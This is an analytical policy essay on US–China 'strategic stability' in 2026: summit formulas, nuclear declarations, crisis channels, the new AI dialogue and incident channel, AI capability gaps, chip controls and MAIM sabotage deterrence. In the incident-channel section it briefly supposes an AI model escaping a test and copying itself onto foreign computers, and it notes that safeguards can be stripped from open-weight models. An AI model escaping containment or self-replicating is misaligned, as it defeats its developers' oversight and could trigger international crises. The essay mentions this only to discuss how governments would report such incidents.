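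China gave its definition first. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary of the May 14 talks, Xi divides "constructive strategic stability" into four elements. Cooperation should be the mainstay of the relationship, competition should stay within "proper limits", differences should be manageable, and both countries should be able to expect peace. Xi says the formula will guide relations for the next three years and beyond, past the end of Trump's term. In the summary, Trump praises Xi and promises to handle differences properly, but does not use Xi's phrase.

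None of the four elements mentions weapons, and none explains what the "proper limits" are. Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closer to explaining them at a briefing after the summit. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, he said the "bottom line" was that both countries must respect each other's social systems, core interests and right to development, and abide by their three joint communiqués. These are the agreements of 1972, 1979 and 1982 on which US–China relations rest. In the 1982 communiqué, Washington said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. Under Wang's definition, Beijing could call a large new arms sale to Taiwan a breach of strategic stability. It could perhaps say the same of American limits on technology exports, on the grounds that they violate its right to development.

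Washington described a different kind of agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", but does not define strategic stability. The fact sheet's only other use of "stability" refers to stability for businesses and consumers. The "cornerstone" of the agreement was two new institutions, a Board of Trade to manage trade in non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment where the two governments would discuss investment.

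In September the wording moved slightly toward Beijing's. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the formula first, now on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xi said the two sides had added "new substance" to it, according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). Wang had used "respect" in May to introduce most of Beijing's conditions. But the White House kept its own wording, without "respect", in the title of its September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

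| | China, May | United States, May | China, September | United States, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | Four elements, plus Wang's "bottom line" | Fairness and reciprocity | Respect, fairness and reciprocity | "Fair and reciprocal", in the title |
| Taiwan | "The most important issue" | Not mentioned | In the account of the talks, but not among the eight outcomes | Not mentioned |
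| Trade | "Generally balanced and positive outcomes" | Two boards, aircraft and farm goods | Board of Trade and a $30 billion tariff arrangement | Board of Trade begins work; Chinese purchases of coal |

Xi warned in May that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". In September he asked Washington to keep opposing Taiwan independence, Xinhua reported. Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) noted that the American text, by contrast, did not mention Taiwan. China's list of eight outcomes does not mention it either, which suggests that Xi raised the subject but the two sides agreed on nothing new. Trump may still have discussed Taiwan. Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) counts rhetorical concessions on Taiwan among Beijing's gains in May.

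The two accounts came closer on Iran. In May the White House said both leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Davenport pointed out that Chinese statements did not confirm this. In September both governments said Iran should honor its commitment not to develop one. They can evidently agree on wording about a third country's nuclear weapons, as their experts did about North Korea's in 2015. Neither government's May account mentions American or Chinese nuclear weapons, nor does China's list of September outcomes.

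Most of the practical results were economic. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders extended their trade truce by two months and that China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. The two leaders also agreed to start a dialogue on AI. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the September meeting left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

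### How analysts read the formula

Liu thinks Washington wanted the rivalry calm enough to produce economic and political gains, while Beijing wanted to change how the two countries described their relationship. She sees the boards as a way to keep trade disputes from becoming crises while leaving out the hardest subjects, such as advanced semiconductors and military technology. She thinks the ambiguity helped both governments because it let Trump promote deals and Xi a doctrine.

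Clarke (2026), an Australian specialist on China, calls the phrase a *tifa*, an authoritative formula that Communist Party leaders use to convey their priorities. During most of Biden's presidency, Washington seemed to want "guardrails" for the rivalry more than Beijing did. Clarke thinks Beijing now wants them because it sees the United States as a declining power that has become more willing to use force. Peking University's *New Positioning Sets Guardrails for China-US Relations While Expanding Shared Interests* (2026), which presents the views of the scholar Wang Dong, also describes the formula in terms of guardrails. Clarke doubts that Washington accepted the substance of the phrase, but he expects Beijing to count Washington's acceptance of the wording as a win.

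Analysts disagree about where the words came from. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that Trump had unexpectedly accepted a Chinese framework. But Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, says American officials suggested "strategic stability" while preparing for the summit and the Chinese added "constructive". Wu (2026), in *Sino-US relations after Xi-Trump summit*, treats this as evidence that Washington now values stability above competition, so this account helps his argument. Both accounts could be true if Washington proposed the term and Beijing defined it.

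Wu also writes that US–Soviet stability rested mainly on each side's ability to destroy the other, whereas the new kind relies on cooperation and managing differences. This definition is close to the view of China's holistic school. Because it leaves out mutual vulnerability, Trump could accept "strategic stability" without conceding anything about missile defense.

Beijing has not given up the narrower meaning of strategic stability. Xi used the phrase with Washington to describe the whole relationship, but less than a week after the Beijing summit, he and Putin used it partly to judge an American weapon, criticizing Golden Dome for damaging strategic stability. If Washington and Beijing had agreed on a meaning at the summit, that criticism would have belonged in US–China talks.

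Two years earlier, Tong Zhao had said that the Chinese leaders' real aim was "political stability", and Wang's "bottom line" also closely matches this. The match is good evidence for Zhao's account of what the leaders mean by stability, but it does not show that the same aims drove the nuclear build-up.

### The memorandum on military crises

During the September visit, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). On China's list of outcomes, the agreement comes after the eight numbered items.

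Both governments had shown some interest in military communication beforehand. In May Xi called for better use of military channels, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had pressed for more communication between the militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that such mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

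In mid-November officials were still negotiating. The South China Morning Post, as relayed by the Russian magazine Profile, reported that disagreements within the Trump administration had slowed the talks and that both sides hoped to finish around the Shenzhen summit. The summit's declaration does not mention the memorandum.

A crisis channel could improve crisis stability in the narrow sense. If an American ship collided with a Chinese one near Taiwan, officers who could reach each other might establish that it was an accident before either government put its forces on alert. But the channel would help only if both sides kept answering. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 because of US arms sales to Taiwan, so it might also stop answering during a crisis over Taiwan, when the channel would be most needed.

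### The Shenzhen declaration

On November 19 Xi, Trump and Putin met during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. In its opening paragraph, published by Xinhua, they commit to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". Four numbered points follow, on United Nations reform, petroleum supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, they repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They give no date, agenda or level of representation for the dialogue.

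In January 2022 the leaders of the five recognized nuclear powers had repeated the same 1985 sentence about nuclear war in a longer statement. They said nuclear weapons should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war, and reaffirmed that they did not aim their weapons at one another. They also restated their disarmament obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and said they wanted to prevent an arms race. The Shenzhen declaration contains none of these additions, and Britain and France did not sign it. Its main advance on the 2022 text is the promise of a specific dialogue.

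The 2022 statement had little visible effect. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and Washington then broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after three meetings under Biden, according to Arms Control Today. China's arsenal also kept growing. The same sentence in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that any of the three governments will change its forces.

Xi's own remarks in Shenzhen may be more significant. He said nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", much as China had said in 1964. But he did not repeat China's condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates with them. Beijing may be relaxing this condition, or Xi may simply have avoided an argument with his guests.

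Trump's comments that morning suggest the demand for cuts remains. According to Arms Control Today, he told Fox News that China was building nuclear weapons "hot and heavy" and that he would love it to stop. By his account, "they" were willing to stop but asked whether he would give up 2,000 American weapons in return. He said deep cuts would be hard for him, although he thought a country needed only about ten nuclear weapons.

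If the cut applied to usable warheads, the United States would go from 3,700 to 1,700, a reduction of about 54 percent. It would still have nearly three times China's current 620. The exchange Trump described would also be easier to negotiate than China's official position, because China would stop building in return for American cuts instead of requiring those cuts before talks. But Trump's account was casual and second-hand, and he attributed the offer only to "they". Beijing cannot be said to have made such an offer unless a Chinese official repeats the figure or it is taken up in the dialogue.

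Trump seems to have been thinking more about trade that day. *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties* (Renshaw and Singh, 2026) reports that he opened his separate meeting with Xi by crediting the board with improving "a very lopsided relationship". Chinese arms control specialists make much the same complaint about the two nuclear arsenals, but Trump was talking about tariffs.

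### Which steps toward convergence they have taken

The United States and China have taken the first step toward convergence by both using the phrase "strategic stability". In May they shared it only loosely, since each government attached its own conditions to it. The Shenzhen declaration is better evidence of shared language because both presidents endorsed a single text that also deals with nuclear weapons.

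The two governments have not taken the second step, which is to agree on shared criteria. The only detailed conditions in the 2026 texts are Beijing's, and they are political. An official could not use either government's account to decide whether a new silo field or an interceptor in orbit makes a first strike more tempting. The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won could in principle supply a criterion, since a government that believes it has little reason to buy weapons for winning one. But endorsing the statement does not prevent Washington from building Golden Dome to limit damage or Beijing from filling its silos.

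The two governments also have not taken the third step, since no text from 2026 limits either arsenal. The crisis memorandum would be a shared practice, but two militaries can agree to answer each other's calls in a crisis without agreeing on what makes a nuclear force stabilizing.

It is still early to call the new dialogue a failure. Washington and Moscow took five years to get from the 1985 sentence to the 1990 criteria, even though they were already negotiating limits. An early sign of progress would be an agreement between the United States and China to notify each other of missile launches. Both countries already have such agreements with Russia, and a new one would not require China to reveal how many warheads it has.

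## What the two governments have agreed on AI

Official US–China talks on artificial intelligence began under President Biden, two years before Trump and Xi made the subject part of their summits.

| Date | Commitment | Who announced it | Whether the other government confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None; officials exchanged views in Geneva | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Yes |
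| May 2026 | To start government talks on AI | China | In practice, by joining the talks in September |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Yes, but under different names |
| November 19, 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump | Not in China's account of the meeting |
| November 20, 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | China's account has only a general call for human control |

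### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments recognized a need for formal talks on AI in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), which calls the results "modest". Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

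Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. But China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator also took part in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China may have had technical staff available but preferred to put diplomats in charge. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilize the whole relationship, as climate talks once were, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. The broad and narrow meanings of strategic stability differ in much the same way.

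In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the talks of September 2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either government could still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, find the other's launchers or recommend a response. This matters most for launch on warning, which would give leaders only minutes to decide. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a president ordered retaliation because of it, the order would still comply with the statement, since a human made the decision. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance.

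The statement probably required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make the decision. But it is more specific than anything the two governments said about nuclear weapons in 2026, because it rules out a particular practice.

The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American administration in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how it was staffed.

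### The agreement to resume talks

Trump was vague about AI after the Beijing summit of May 2026. He told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails". He said they had also discussed the H200, an advanced AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. China announced a new AI dialogue after the visit. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on US–China technology relations, called the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

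The talks took four months to arrange. In July the governments had not settled on dates, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the American side. The talks were to be the first official US–China talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term.

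Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed both trade and AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng at economic talks in New York on September 20. The account of the meeting in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence at the end saying that they also discussed AI. There may have been a separate session on AI, but neither government published an agenda or a list of participants.

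Trump and Xi then described their aims differently. On the day of their White House summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi called at the summit for safeguards to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public.

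### The September texts

Both governments published the result on September 26 in almost the same words. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua published the Chinese one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | "Established" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
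| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Such similar wording suggests that officials negotiated it together, unlike the accounts they published in May. The body of the American fact sheet also matched Beijing's version of the summit formula, including the word "respect".

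The two governments' accounts differed mainly on what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Xinhua's list of outcomes uses only "AI", and Chinese officials have not confirmed that Xi agreed to the change.

The term "superintelligence" (SI) could cause confusion in a formal agreement. AI researchers generally use it for a system far more capable than humans at nearly everything, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. If a future agreement restricted SI without defining it, one government could argue that an ordinary targeting program was not covered. For now, both governments seem to understand that they mean the same technology.

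In the dialogue text, the governments commit to exchange views, and in the channel text, they commit to set up a means of communication. Neither text limits AI systems.

### How the incident channel would work

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A fuller copy of the story, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that the testing would take place before models were released and that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

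*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 with a memorandum that specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, but Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent led the negotiations over the channel, but the Treasury would not necessarily staff it.

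It is also unclear what would trigger an alert. Bessent has said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. To send one, a government would have to learn about the incident, perhaps from a private company, and be willing to admit it to a rival.

If an American company's model escaped from a test and began copying itself onto computers abroad, that would probably count as a serious incident under any definition. An early warning could stop Beijing from mistaking it for an American cyberattack. It is less clear whether an attack on American hospitals by a criminal gang using a Chinese model would count. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so Washington might expect a warning. Beijing could answer that the gang was responsible and the model had worked normally.

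Models that anyone can download complicate this further, because the developer may not know who is running them. Brookings lists several questions the dialogue still has to settle, including how to treat these open models, China's access to American models, and the connection to chip controls.

### Whether the November round took place

Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of AI talks in November. The talks were still pending on November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had interpreted the promised "next exchange" as that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. If the presidents' conversation counts as the next round, the round took place on November 19. But the meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, so the presidents are very unlikely to have compared methods for testing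 AI models.

Trump gave the first account of the agreement, telling NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the phrase requires nothing of officials or companies.

Bessent announced a more specific result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the commitment, which differ in how much they would restrict. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

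The first version might require a person to approve each target that a drone selects. The last would allow a general to order an attack and then leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", the standard in the Lima statement, since a person who only monitors a system is arguably involved. The Shenzhen commitment is broader than the one in Lima because it covers conventional weapons, but it is less exact.

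China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's version. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces Xinhua's official account of the meeting, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or minimum guardrails. Beijing may well have agreed to what Bessent described, which resembles the Lima statement and Xi's own words, but other governments have only an American official's television interview as evidence. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

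### The split over rules, and the chip restrictions

Trump opposed global AI rules on the same day that he endorsed minimum guardrails. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he said in Shenzhen that the United States was against global regulation that could control the technology. BigGo Finance reports that he also said he would not allow it. The two positions are compatible if he wants a few understandings with Xi but no international regulator. His language had at least softened since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

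Xi again urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. This reverses their usual roles in nuclear diplomacy, in which Washington proposes talks and Beijing says conditions are not ripe. But Xi did not publicly name any restriction that China would accept on its own AI systems, and Trump did not say what his guardrails would restrict.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including through data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. He insisted that the military commitment had "nothing to do with competition". Beijing may not accept that separation, since in May Foreign Minister Wang Yi had made respect for China's "right to development" part of strategic stability.

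George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the two governments may prefer to start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips. He expects early results there to build trust (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### How the AI talks compare with the nuclear talks

The AI talks have involved much more senior officials than the nuclear talks. An American assistant secretary and a Chinese department head conducted the nuclear meeting of November 2023, while a cabinet member, Bessent, and a vice premier, He, discussed AI in New York. The record of the unofficial nuclear talks suggests that dialogue changes policy only when the participants can influence their leaders. If so, the seniority of the AI negotiators is an advantage. But Bessent and He are mainly economic officials, and neither country's defense ministry has a publicly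 announced role in the AI dialogue, although the militaries would have to carry out any promise about autonomous weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports the September agreement on military crisis communication, but that agreement is separate from the AI channel.

Beijing suspended nuclear talks over Taiwan in 2024, but so far it has not publicly made the AI talks depend on the issue. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi warns about Taiwan immediately after discussing AI, but the order of topics does not prove that he connected them. Xi met Trump despite the chip restrictions, but these were a modest test of Beijing's willingness to keep talking during disputes, and a large arms sale to Taiwan would be a harder one.

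The AI talks are more closely connected to trade, because the same senior officials handle both. Beijing might hesitate to walk out of the AI talks if doing so endangered tariff cuts it wants. A trade dispute could also stop the AI talks, and the current tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may have to decide whether to extend the truce.

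The two governments have left the key terms undefined in both nuclear weapons and AI. They did not define "strategic stability" partly because either government could have used a precise meaning against the other. Defining "AI incident" carries a similar risk. If the term covered every cyberattack that used a Chinese model, Beijing might have to report embarrassing cases regularly. If it covered every model that broke out of a test, American companies might have to reveal failures to their main foreign rival.

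But definitions matter more for an incident channel than for a summit statement. An official who learns that a model has escaped has to decide within hours whether to warn the other government, and nothing Washington and Beijing have published would help with that decision.

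## Whether near-parity in AI changes China's incentives

According to the unequal-power explanation, China refuses nuclear limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. By the same reasoning, China should be more willing to accept limits on AI, because its models are close to the best American ones. This argument assumes that China's models really are that close, that a close competitor gains from limits, and that AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for the comparison to hold.

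### How far behind Chinese models are

Some estimates compare test scores. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals in October, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already described the gap as almost completely closed, and Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford put it at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg and Stanford probably used different tests.

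A small gap between high test scores can also hide a large difference in error rates. If one model answers 95 percent of the questions correctly and another answers 92 percent, the second makes 60 percent more mistakes.

Other estimates measure by how many months Chinese models trail American models of similar ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, has tracked this lag since 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated it for one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) relays British government tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The lowest estimate comes from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which cites an American analyst's report that China has caught up.

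| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Clark | Two Chinese open-weight models, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | A couple of weeks |

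How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the task. One general ranking placed it behind only two American models. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study by British and American institutes, found it far behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in a browser engine, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so about 20 times.

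Two months later another Chinese company, Zhipu, did better. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Washington can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in this field. Their own example implies a lag of about five months, only slightly shorter than six. Their stronger point is that a five-month lead gives little protection when the Chinese developer publishes its model and anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

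### Chips, money and people

China is much weaker in computing power. American export controls limit its access to the best chips, and the November restrictions extend to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects to release major models a year or more apart, instead of every six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. Tencent has also delayed its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

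Longer intervals between releases would widen the gap even if each new Chinese model were as competitive as the last. Suppose a company releases a model that matches the American frontier of five months earlier. If its next release comes six months later, it will be 11 months behind just before that release. If the next release takes a year, it will be 17 months behind, which is more than the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded.

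Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. American companies have become better at preventing this, and The Business Times reports that their safeguards helped delay Zhipu's next flagship model. Zhipu has meanwhile released a smaller model and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If that is right, Chinese companies can partly make up for losing access to American models' answers.

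China's position in AI depends partly on chips and model outputs that the United States can restrict. The United States cannot constrain China's nuclear build-up in the same way, because China can dig silos without American components.

The United States also leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and in notable models, with 50 to China's 30, according to Caixin Global. Research talent appears more even, since China produced 41 percent of the top papers. But papers are a rough measure of talent because they do not measure experience training very large models.

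China's greatest strengths are its many capable developers and the reach of their models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. The House committees found that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at the price and performance businesses want. China is thus a near-peer in released models, research and distribution, but not in computing power or investment. It also has not been the first to reach a new level of capability.

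### Whether a close competitor gains from limits

As with warheads, the effect of a limit depends on its form. A freeze on each country's stock of advanced chips would preserve the American lead. The same cap for both countries on the computing power used to train a single model would probably restrain American companies first, because they have more to spend. Identical safety tests would treat both countries alike, but would delay whichever company was about to release a model.

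A country that is catching up has a reason to refuse a freeze. By Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, China closed four-fifths of the gap in less than a year, so stopping now would mean giving up further gains. But if the chip restrictions reverse that trend, a pause could become more attractive to Beijing because it would hold American companies back while China developed its own chips. China might then favor limits because it expected to fall behind, which is the opposite of the near-parity argument.

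Close competition can also make both sides less willing to slow down. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, models technology races and finds them particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety testing and keep its lead, but a country five months ahead could not.

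Nuclear history gives the near-parity argument some support. Boudreaux and colleagues, as described by Hatz, compare two American-backed proposals. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability", which the United States and China do not yet do.

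China's record fits the argument poorly. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when Chinese models were further behind American ones, so his interest in shared rules predates near-parity. He has repeated his call for them as the gap has narrowed, but he still has not named limits for China's own models.

### What China proposes

In the 2023 initiative, China called for human control of AI, risk-based testing, and an equal right for every country to develop the technology. It opposed exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2024 it led a UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. These proposals mostly concern access and representation, and none limits computing power or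 model capabilities.

In nuclear diplomacy, Beijing asks the stronger country to cut its forces, while in AI it mainly asks that country to stop withholding technology. Washington could make large nuclear cuts and still have more warheads than China, but lifting its chip controls would directly strengthen its main competitor.

Beijing would find a limit on open-weight models harder to accept. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state investors help developers sustain heavy losses. A ban on publishing models that can build complete cyberattacks would restrict Chinese companies more than American ones, which mostly keep their best models closed. As with nuclear transparency, China would lose more from a formally equal rule. But Beijing has reportedly considered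 restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and if it did, it would lose less from such a ban.

### Chip controls as a sign of American aims

Chip controls could become Beijing's main evidence in AI talks that Washington seeks superiority, as missile defense is in nuclear talks. The November rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil because the chips might reach China. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the rule ran counter to the two sides' understandings. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of departing from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures. Both complaints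 fit Beijing's broad definition of strategic stability.

The dispute over chip controls differs from the one over missile defense in three ways. American officials denied for years that homeland missile defense was aimed at China, but they acknowledge that chip controls are. Chip controls already affect Chinese companies, while missile defenses would be used only in a war. Chip controls are also easier to bargain over, because Washington can license some chips and not others.

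China is building more missiles to overcome American defenses and, similarly, developing its own chips to escape American controls. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) say the restrictions limit China's access to advanced chips in the short term but add to its incentive to make them itself. If China succeeds, Washington will have less to offer in a negotiation.

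The United States replies that the rule enforces existing restrictions. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department wants to stop restricted users from renting computing power that they could not legally import as chips. The House committees argue more broadly that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and that cheap Chinese models could leave American businesses dependent on Beijing, as Huawei's network equipment once did. They also cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

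These are reasonable grounds for restricting some access, but they do not rule out a wish for superiority. The committees describe America as "racing" to build superintelligence. Their argument also gives Washington a reason not to negotiate. If American officials think China's progress depends on copied answers and rented chips, they may prefer to cut off both before treating China as an equal. American opponents of mutual vulnerability similarly want to reduce China's ability to retaliate rather than accept it.

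So far, chip controls have been less of an obstacle to talks than to any agreement that would require Beijing to trust American intentions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some American strategists would base stability in AI on threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes it as a form of deterrence in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. For example, if American spies learned that China was about to train a system that could give it dominance, the United States might corrupt the training with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, bomb the data center. China could do the same to an American project, and if both governments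 expected such sabotage, neither would try to gain dominance.

Chinese officials do not appear to have responded to MAIM publicly, but their positions on similar questions suggest how they might. They could welcome a way for the country that is behind in AI to stop the leader, much as a small nuclear arsenal lets a weak country deter a strong one. But they object to American plans for destroying missiles before launch, and MAIM also depends on attacking early. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, combines it with measures to make the United States more competitive in AI, and Beijing might take these as proof that Washington still wanted to lead.

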